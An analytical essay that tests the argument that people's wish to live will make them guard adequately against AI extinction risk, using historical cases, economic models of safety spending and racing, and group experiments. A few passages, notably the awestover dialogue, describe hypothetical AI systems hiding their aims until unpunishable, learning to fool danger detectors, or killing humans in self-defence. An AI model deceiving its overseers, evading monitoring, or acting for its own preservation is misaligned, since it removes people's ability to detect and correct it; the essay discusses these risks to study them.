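# The will-to-survive argument against AI risk, tested on how societies have met new lethal threats

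## The argument that people will take care because they want to live

Some AI researchers expect machines to overtake people at nearly every mental task, a stage they call superintelligence, and fear that such machines could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of the most common replies from sceptics has little to do with the technology. They argue that nobody wants to die, so the engineers who build AI, the officials who could stop them and the voters who choose the officials will take enough care in time.

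According to the will-to-survive argument, people will take adequate precautions against a threat that could kill them because they want to live. People reasoned this way about famine, nuclear war and the exhaustion of oil long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The argument can be tested against the record of how societies responded to the many lethal threats they have already met.

### Four premises

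Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People want to live.
2. They will see the threat in time.
3. Those who see it can act.
4. The action will be enough.

The wish to live gives people a motive to avoid a lethal threat, but they must also see it in time, be able to act, and do enough to stop it. Seeing it in time depends on how the danger becomes apparent and whether anyone gains by hiding it. Their ability to act depends on who controls its source and whether rivals will hold back too. How much they must do depends on how hard the problem is, and high stakes do not make it easier.

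The sinking of the *Titanic* shows that wanting to live doesn't ensure that people take enough care. A reader cited it in reply to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 essay by Stefan Schubert that defends a mild version of the argument. Everyone aboard wanted to live, and they had more than two and a half hours after the ship struck the iceberg before it sank. Many lifeboats still left with empty seats. Even full boats could not have held everyone, because the owners had decided how many to carry before the voyage, and the passengers could not add more that night.

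The argument also needs all of its premises to be true in the same case. If people saw a threat in time in 80% of cases, could act in 80% of those, and did enough in 80% of those, the argument would be right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A defender can fairly reply that societies often get more than one try, since many dangers do a little harm before they do a lot.

### A law, a presumption and a bias

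The late Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, held the boldest version. According to his "law of slow-moving disasters", humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. Thomas Malthus predicted famine, but farmers improved their methods. A generation grew up expecting a nuclear war that never came. Oil was supposed to run out, and American debt was supposed to wreck the economy. In a telephone interview included in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, Adams extended the law to the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He thought the Singularity was very probable and likely to turn out all right, because "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed."

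The examples are weaker than they look. Readers of Schubert's essay pointed out that Malthus had described what would happen if population grew without limit, which it did not, and that the American deficit had shrunk while the debt kept growing. Nuclear war is the worst fit, because it was avoided at least once by luck, and a list of disasters that did not happen does not separate luck from foresight. awestover's *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) retells the night in 1983 when a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide, and told his commanders that the alarm was false before he knew that it was.

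A single counterexample is also enough to refute a law, and readers of the review gave several, including tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade. If Adams had replied that nobody really saw those coming, and counted every disaster that strikes as unseen, his law would fit any outcome and would be no reason to worry less about AI.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more careful case in January 2020 to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. MacAskill's estimate of existential risk this century (the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin) had dropped from 20%, a figure he had adopted in deference to his colleague Toby Ord, to 1%, which was his own. Part of his reasoning was that even if the 300 million people in the United States cared nothing for foreigners or future generations, cutting the chance of extinction by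 one percentage point would be worth "many trillions of dollars" to them. So if the risk is high, he argued, "something's gone wildly wrong" in how they make decisions.

The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the figure that policymakers use to price small reductions in the risk of death. In the United States it is about $10 million, which means that 10,000 people would each pay about $1,000 for a measure expected to save one of them. Multiplying $10 million by 300 million people and by 0.01 gives $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year.

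In support, MacAskill argued that people seldom accept a risk of death much above 1% and are systematically too cautious about new technologies that kill. MacAskill added that killing everybody is very hard when "everyone wants to survive". Wiblin objected that the United States should have done far more to stop nuclear arsenals from growing, and that the Soviet Union had kept its biological weapons programme for internal bureaucratic reasons. MacAskill granted a large exception for wartime, which would account for about 90% of the risk because countries at war do things that are stupid even by their own standards.

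Wiblin saw AI as a second exception. He thought the most plausible way to kill everyone was to create a new agent bent on doing it, and he found the 1% figure believable only once he and MacAskill had put AI aside. MacAskill's doubts about AI in that conversation were mostly technical and depended little on the trillions of dollars. He expected developers to make a system smarter gradually, watch how it behaved and switch it off if it misbehaved.

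*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a high level of existential risk would require "some truly major failure of rationality". With AI, it argues, the people in control of a superintelligent system would have to be deluded about the danger, or willing to gamble their lives for a little more power. The paper estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. It says this wish to survive could be turned into action by a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

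Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a major failure of rationality is "the default state of affairs for anything requiring a modicum of foresight." Shah noted that ageing has killed nearly everyone who did not die of something else first, yet people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on research against it. The comparison is not quite fair to MacAskill, because for most of history nobody had a credible treatment for ageing, and it is not obviously irrational to refuse to pay for a remedy that may not exist. But people who refuse to pay for AI safety could make the same excuse.

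I think the real trouble with the sum is

 that it measures only the wish to live. It gives the price people would pay if someone offered them a safer world for sale, and nobody can: no citizen can buy the reduction alone, and everyone would enjoy it whoever paid. MacAskill does not claim otherwise. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate held that March, MacAskill did not expect anyone to spend such sums and offered them as a gauge of latent desire, which growing evidence of danger would progressively mobilise. That is a forecast about seeing and acting, and it needs evidence of its own.

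Schubert makes a much weaker claim than either of them. He uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean underestimating how much people will do to avert a predicted disaster. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would cause chaos by misreading the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most such cases catastrophe was possible and hard work prevented it.

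On this account, the bias has two causes. First, forecasters extend trends because that is easier than working out how people will respond to them. Second, listeners, and often speakers, mistake warnings for predictions. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, whereas a warning is what the speaker expects unless somebody acts. "The reservoir will be dry by August" could be either, but as a prediction it will usually prove too gloomy, because somebody usually rations the water. Schubert adds that speakers have a motive for blurring the two. Everyone knows that some action will follow, so "disaster unless we act" moves few people. A flat prediction of disaster moves more people to act, which helps to prevent the disaster.

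*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* builds on this and recommends conditional forecasts: one probability if governments do nothing, another if they respond. A reader of that post added that an accurate unconditional forecast normally exists too. If f(p) is the true probability of disaster after a forecaster announces the probability p, and f is continuous, then f(p) = p for some p between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who announces that value will be right. In an invented example, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing a 60% risk frightens people into cutting the true risk to 30%, while if the forecaster announces 0%, nobody acts and the true risk is 60%. A forecast of 40% is accurate, because the true risk is then also 40%.

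Schubert worried about that last case: "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions." The will-to-survive argument is an optimistic prediction. If the public is persuaded that humanity will cope, people may put in less of the effort that coping depends on.

Schubert also set the claim apart from Adams's law when a reader brought the law up. Sleepwalk bias is one reason to shade a gloomy forecast upwards, and other reasons may outweigh it; people could on balance still be too optimistic about existential risk. Those who study such risks may have corrected for the bias already, or overcorrected. And sleepwalking does happen. Schubert expects it more often when:

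- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- it is unclear whether it will come, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it, as with the financial crisis of 2008 and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities);
- people can observe it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out, as with climate change;
- conflict gets in the way, as in 1914, or free riding does, which means leaving others to pay for a protection from which one benefits anyway;
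- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

These conditions can make the later premises fail. Speed, obscurity and distraction keep people from seeing the threat in time, conflict and free riding keep them from acting, and technical difficulty makes the action fall short. Schubert guesses that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers people are likely to sleepwalk into and other dangers. If so, a general correction towards optimism helps little in judging any particular danger, and least in judging AI, which Schubert had tentatively put among the exceptions.

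### Sceptics and economists on AI

Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) is the fullest defence of the later premises for AI. Barnett disputes "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories of AI catastrophe. Barnett argues that people think ahead, often heed experts and naturally care about not being killed, and that AI will improve visibly over years, which leaves time to study its failures. Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, a British safety summit and the talk of legislation in Congress, all of which came while AI had done little harm. The essay gives a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

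Barnett acknowledged that governments might act forcefully and still fail, because they had designed the rules badly or because the technical problem was too hard. The evidence that they will act has also proved less solid than it looked, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation shows that attention can lapse, though it does not refute a forecast that runs to 2035.

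*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that people would see the threat in time. It notes that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. Before a hostile system could do without humanity, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. Each step in that long process would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene, and so "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming credible. The paper supports some research on extinction risk but opposes making that risk a global priority.

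A checkpoint helps only if people read it as a warning, but an automated factory is also what its investors hoped for. awestover makes this point in a dialogue between Bob and Alice. Bob trusts that small catastrophes will come first and that people will then coordinate because no one wants to die. Alice answers that companies have commercial reasons to believe their systems are safe, and that people get used to each new ability until it seems normal. A clever system might hide its aims until nobody could punish it. Even a plain sign of danger could become an argument for going faster, so that the right country or company gets there first. Developers who have spent heavily may keep training a system until their danger detector stops raising alarms, which may only teach the system to fool the detector.

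Alice's replies describe ways things could go wrong but don't establish how often they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk, went further in 2017 and argued that no event would ever make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky was picturing a small team in a basement suddenly producing a superintelligence, whereas AI has advanced in full public view. Barnett has the stronger case on how AI has developed, but people can watch it advance without agreeing that it is time to act, and Yudkowsky thought they would never agree.

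The economist Joshua Gans reached a hopeful conclusion by another route, after a conference on the economics of transformative AI where quite a few participants thought superintelligence might well kill everyone. Gans observes, "We are not slowing down AI development because its economic value is too high." As Gans understands the fear, a superintelligence would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. Gans argues that people who value it so highly have no reason to threaten it, so it would have no need to kill them. Gans still calls it "vital to take ASI risk seriously" and sees a nearer danger in malicious people with powerful AI.

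This argument relies on the machine's motives for safety, not on human caution, so it differs from the will-to-survive argument. Its starting point even counts against that one, since people who have heard that AI may kill them are continuing with it because it is profitable. This argument's conclusion also follows only if self-defence is the sole motive for killing, but Richards and colleagues list competition for resources among the ways one species has wiped out another.

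### What a fair test needs

Debates of this kind soon turn into an exchange of examples, which can't resolve the disagreement until both sides agree on what counts as success. Readers of the review of Adams's book had this problem when they considered whether the world dealt with Hitler in time, since he killed millions but fewer than he meant to. One reader counted American tobacco policy as a success because regulation and education had reduced the death toll within a few decades. Another replied that deaths worldwide were still rising some sixty years after research had established that smoking kills. This reader proposed that death rates should have peaked everywhere by 2000 at the latest, since rich countries had by then shown that it could be done.

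Adequate precaution here means acting early and strongly enough to prevent most of the avoidable harm, judged by what people knew at the time. A society does not fail merely because somebody died or because it missed a danger that no one could have detected. But a remedy that comes after most of the preventable deaths is inadequate, however thorough it is. By this standard, the response to tobacco fails even in the United States, where tobacco still killed about 400,000 smokers a year, on the figures those readers were using.

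The cases must also be chosen without regard to how they ended. Adams listed disasters that did not happen and Adams's critics listed disasters that did, but adding to either list does not refute the other. One reader of Schubert asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings, and admitted that it would be hard to gather. Even a perfect sample could not include a threat that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it.

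Adams assumed that slow disasters are the safe ones, and Schubert's first condition for sleepwalking, a catastrophe too fast for anyone to react to, also suggests that speed adds to the danger. Other evidence suggests the opposite. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes "Slow Problems" in which hardly noticeable changes add up over decades. American political appointees, who stay about two years on average, tend to give such problems low priority if they notice them at all. Imminent danger can provoke a strong if short-lived response, which *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* calls the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to".

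Part of the confusion comes from latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it does. A smoker may develop cancer decades after the first cigarette. During a long latency there are few deaths to count, and by the time the deaths mount up, millions more people have already been exposed. A slow disaster may therefore give people much less time to respond than it seems to, unless its damage shows from the start.

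Speed therefore needs a separate score from legibility. A threat is legible if most people can see and agree on its harm, cause and victims. It is contested if people, often those who profit from its source, publicly dispute its existence, size or cause. Both slow and fast threats can be either legible or contested. The year 2000 date fault was slow and legible, with a deadline that anyone could read off a calendar. Tobacco was slow and contested, because its makers spent decades disputing the science. The flooding of the *Titanic* was fast and, once the bow began to sink, legible to everyone aboard. The financial crisis of 2008 was fast and contested, with bankers and regulators still disagreeing about whether there was any danger. If people usually take adequate precautions against slow, legible threats but not against slow, contested ones, then slowness cannot be what protects them.

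A warning shot can change a threat's legibility score, sometimes overnight, so each threat has to be scored as it appeared when precaution could still have prevented most of the harm. If threats are scored afterwards, nearly every one that a society dealt with will look as though it had been obvious, and the test will find that people always respond to obvious threats.

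## What economic models say a wish to survive is worth

Economists have tried to estimate in dollars how much people want to live, and their estimates support the will-to-survive argument. MacAskill got his $30 trillion from a single multiplication. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started with the same value of a statistical life and calculated how much safety would be worth buying.

### The price of a 1% risk

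*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. That is more than a year's output per head in the United States, about $85,000, because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, the payment spread over that period comes to 5–10% of income a year.

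Jones compares this with Covid. Americans cut back their economic activity at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and in an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that it was worth giving up far more, 28% of GDP, to escape the pandemic. But the comparison with Covid makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own chance of infection that same week, whatever their neighbours did, while someone who pays for AI safety research gets almost nothing back unless a great many others pay too.

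In Jones's model, one representative person has an income *y* and spends part of it, *x*, on lowering a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u is the enjoyment of consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, V is the value of the rest of life, and β is a discount for having to wait. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into

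s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So even on cautious guesses, the person should spend nearly 2% of income on staying alive.

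The full model adds diminishing returns and some risk that no amount of money can remove. Jones ran it with one set of baseline values and then 10 million times with values drawn at random:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
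| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

At the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. That is far more than anyone now spends. If the risk is half as large, the figure falls to 8.3%. Across the simulations, the average was 8.1%, and in 65% of them it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year. These results hold even if people don't care about their descendants.

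In 33% of the simulations, though, the best amount was zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the expected loss of life from the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and the baseline product is 3. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and even a person who badly wanted to live would rationally spend nothing. Low effectiveness is the excuse people have for neglecting research on ageing. Nobody knows how well it applies to AI, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. In the model, every dollar also removes a little more risk, whereas a real danger might not shrink until people had put in some unknown amount of effort.

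### Growing rich enough to be careful

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) extend the argument to the long run. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy the rest matters more. A planner for a rich society will therefore give up more for safety than a planner for a poor one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk may follow a Kuznets curve, as economists have described for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

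The simplest form of the model, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, has two main equations:

C = A · x

δ = k · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate and sets how much people could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction of that amount they do consume, and gives up the rest for safety. C is consumption, δ is the yearly rate of catastrophe, and k is a constant. The risk rises as technology improves and falls as the planner gives up more consumption.

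How far the planner goes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, the enjoyment from consuming slightly more must equal the damage from the added risk:

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

where v is now the value of civilisation's whole future. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows, while v levels off, so δ has to shrink as well. With γ at 1.5, for example, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the risk. If γ is 1 or less, the risk does not fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

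They then simulate a world that starts in 1949, when the superpowers could first fight a nuclear war. The risk reaches 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, counting from today, is about 65%. The simulated planner spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as an unappealing by-product of their simple formula and show how to change it. The remaining 35% chance of catastrophe is harder for a defender of the argument to accept. The planner has full control and makes no mistakes but still prefers some consumption to some safety, so the optimal policy may fall well short of adequate precaution.

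Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against halting growth. If growth stops while existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 63%. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. But this calculation covers only the danger of having a technology, and developing a new one can also be dangerous. If the danger from development grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiment, going faster increases the total risk from development. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, therefore goes too far in concluding from the calculation that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that their result is "not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies", since it depends on rich societies regulating severely.

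According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model had consumption driving the risk, when the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer equations meet this objection because technology (A) now raises the risk (δ) directly. The equations do meet it, but the optimistic result now depends on another assumption, that β is larger than α. This means that a society could always reduce the risk by freezing its living standards and putting all further growth into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. That may be a good reason to study the case where the assumption holds, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

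Timing is a separate problem. A reader of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI mostly talk about 20 to 100. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double. If the danger comes within ten years, people will have to meet it with roughly the wealth they have now, unless AI itself makes them much richer first.

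### One planner or 340 million people

Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, assumes a single planner who decides for everyone, pays for everyone's safety and values every life the spending saves. Without such a planner, people with the same wish to live behave very differently.

Jones's test for zero spending can be applied to one American who decides alone. The product was 3 when the whole country's money protected the whole country. One person's money is only about one 340-millionth as effective at protecting that person's own life, so the product falls to less than a hundred-millionth, and the best amount to spend is nothing. This person may still value their life at $10 million and gladly vote for a tax that costs them $100,000, so this kind of free riding doesn't require carelessness about death.

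The people who create the risk have an even weaker reason to hold back. Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, and each life is valued at $10 million. The builder's expected loss from dying is $10,000, while the expected loss to the country's 340 million people is $3.4 trillion. A builder who expects to make $1 million would still profit from going ahead, even though the country's expected loss is 3.4 million times that amount.

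A rich founder might value their own life at $1 billion instead, which would raise the builder's expected personal loss to $1 million. But a founder that rich is unlikely to be working for $1 million. People also demand much more than a proportional payment for very large risks, so this calculation should not be extended to projects with a 20% or 50% chance of killing everyone. Private and public interests differ most when the odds of disaster are low enough that a builder can honestly say the project will probably be fine.

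The builder in this example is perfectly rational, wants to live and knows the odds, whereas MacAskill argued that a high level of existential risk would need some major failure of rationality. Jones notes at the end of the paper that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning harms that fall on other people, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem, and adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

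### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

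Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know more. With μ set at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

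| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

A defender of the will-to-survive argument can fairly object to the top two rows, because hardly anyone who wants to live thinks losing a race is as bad as dying. The danger drops when enmity is low, and it disappears when teams know nothing about where they stand. But some of it returns once they find out. A weak team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners, and a leader cuts corners when a rival is close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the laboratory, where lagging players chose the unsafe option more readily.

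Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies taking AI from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. The common rule counts only the companies' own stakes, not those of their customers or anyone else, so in this model their selfish wish to avoid ruin would be enough to remove most of the danger if one rule bound them all. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

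The models disagree most about whether rivals might hold back without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the best formal case that they might. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own pace. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety catches up.

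This is close to what the will-to-survive argument predicts, but the risk may have to be very high before the firms hold back. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half the top speed of development. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms do better by holding back together only if racing would bring disaster at a rate of at least 5% a year. At 4% they would rather race, even though that means a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. The firms in the model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared what happened to everyone else.

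Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race already under way. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and whoever deploys the AI creates a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. A country that deploys first expects 10 − 100 = −90. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −100. So it deploys, even though both would have been better off if neither had. If the disaster were twice as bad, the figures would be −190 and −200, and the country would still gain 10 by going first, because its expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever side deploys.

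The example works only if the rival will deploy whatever happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can respond to a pause by pausing too. Tan acknowledges a finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but they found that a large enough shared danger could turn this into a coordination game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. We can't tell from the algebra which description fits the real competitors. Much depends on what they can see of one another, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems for a while.

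### When the most hopeful person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes how builders can go wrong even if they are all friends and care only about the common good. If any one of several people can launch a project alone, the person most optimistic about it decides for all of them. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, expected that a few would do little harm and brought in about two dozen, which multiplied until they were destroying farmland across the country.

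In the model, a project has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If F is the probability distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks a harmful project is worthwhile is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the true value is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. One person would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though nobody is greedy or biased, and the average opinion may be correct.

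The curse is probably weaker among AI companies than these figures suggest. Their researchers read the same papers and worry about the same results, so their errors are not independent, and each extra company adds less risk of a mistake than it would if they were. Bostrom and colleagues' general advice, that people in this position should defer to the group, is also open to doubt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support this advice. But the objection is weaker when a mistake would kill everyone, because nobody could learn from it.

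Builders who understand the curse can partly correct for it by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, each member of a two-person group should act only if the project looks better than neutral by about half the typical error in their estimates. In a four-person group, the margin should be about one full typical error. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest member of the group decide would work nearly as well, because height is unrelated to optimism.

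### Making builders pay the full price

People who create a risk could make the same choice as the planner if they had to bear its whole cost. The builder in the earlier example would drop the project if permission cost $3.4 trillion. Ordinary liability can't do this, because a company pays damages after the harm, and after an extinction no court would be left to collect them. Tan thinks liability could still deter a developer beforehand, because the same fault can cause a disaster that people survive or one that nobody does, and the developer can't tell in advance which it will be. In Tan's model, liability works only if it covers the losses of both sides, not just the developer's own. Tan would combine it with a rule that makes the winner share the prize, which would reduce the incentive to race.

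*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance. Its advantage is that the company pays before anything goes wrong and the insurer can insist on minimum precautions. But at $10 million a life, fully insuring every American would require $3.4 quadrillion of cover, more than a hundred times the country's yearly output, so insurers could sensibly price only much smaller disasters.

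Regulators could instead limit the risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe, combined with a limit on delay so that a rival doesn't catch up. In Gan's scenario, the last and most capable system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. That would take at least 17 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were only about half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits. Gan notes that nobody has measured that productivity in terms of risk, so even a regulator with the public's full support would have to guess at it.

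A national law also cannot bind foreign competitors. A treaty can, as one eventually did for the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the unilateralist's curse can arise with treaties too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when every signatory must ratify an agreement before it takes effect, the one with the lowest opinion of it can block it for everyone.

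## Experiments in which groups must pay to avoid a shared loss

The models of racing give conflicting results on whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back, and none of them involved real people. Since 2008, experimenters have given people money, warned them that they will probably lose it unless the group pays enough to prevent the loss, and recorded what they do. Because the players all want to keep their money and know the rules, the experiments assume the first two premises of the will-to-survive argument, that people want to avoid the harm and see it in time. They test whether people will then act, and whether they will do enough.

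### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, introduced the standard game with several colleagues in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others gave. Players never get their contributions back. If the fund holds at least €120 at the end, they keep whatever money they have left. If the fund falls short, they run a known risk of losing all of that money. Milinski's team set the risk at 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

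If a group splits the cost equally, each player pays €20 and goes home with €20. If nobody pays, each player has €40 but keeps an average of only €4 when the risk of losing it is 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Splitting the cost therefore leaves players better off on average at 90%, no different at 50%, and worse off at 10%.

Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) report in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* that most groups in the 2008 experiment missed the target, and that only about half reached it even at a 90% risk of loss. The failures at 90% count against the will-to-survive argument, but those at 10% don't, since a sensible player facing that risk would have kept the money.

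Each player has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Suppose five players have paid €20 each. The sixth can pay the last €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and expect to keep €4, so paying is better. But the sixth would keep all €40 if one of the others paid the extra €20, and every player can reason like this from the first round. In the 2008 experiment, even the successful groups fell behind the €12 a round needed to stay on schedule, and caught up only near the end.

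Vicens and colleagues ran the 90% version with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73, and every group reached the target. Players started with equal sums in 24 groups and with anything from €20 to €60 in the other 26. The groups paid more than €12 a round early on and stopped once the target was safe. It may have helped that the money was going to plant trees in a nearby park, whereas the 2008 fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Under the same rules and the same risk, half the groups succeeded in one place and all of them in another, so no single experiment can give the rate at which people fail to protect themselves.

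The Barcelona groups shared the burden unevenly. Players who started with €20 gave about 71% of their money, and players who started with €60 gave about 47%.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in Milinski's game know that €120 will prevent the loss. People who face a real danger seldom know how much precaution they need to avoid catastrophe, a problem called threshold uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied this problem in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using a game in which ten players buy poker chips for a common pool. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays each player €0.05. If the pool falls short of a threshold, each player loses €15. Before buying, players propose a total for the group and make a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.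 They also hold €20 that they can't spend on chips, so nobody finishes with a net loss.

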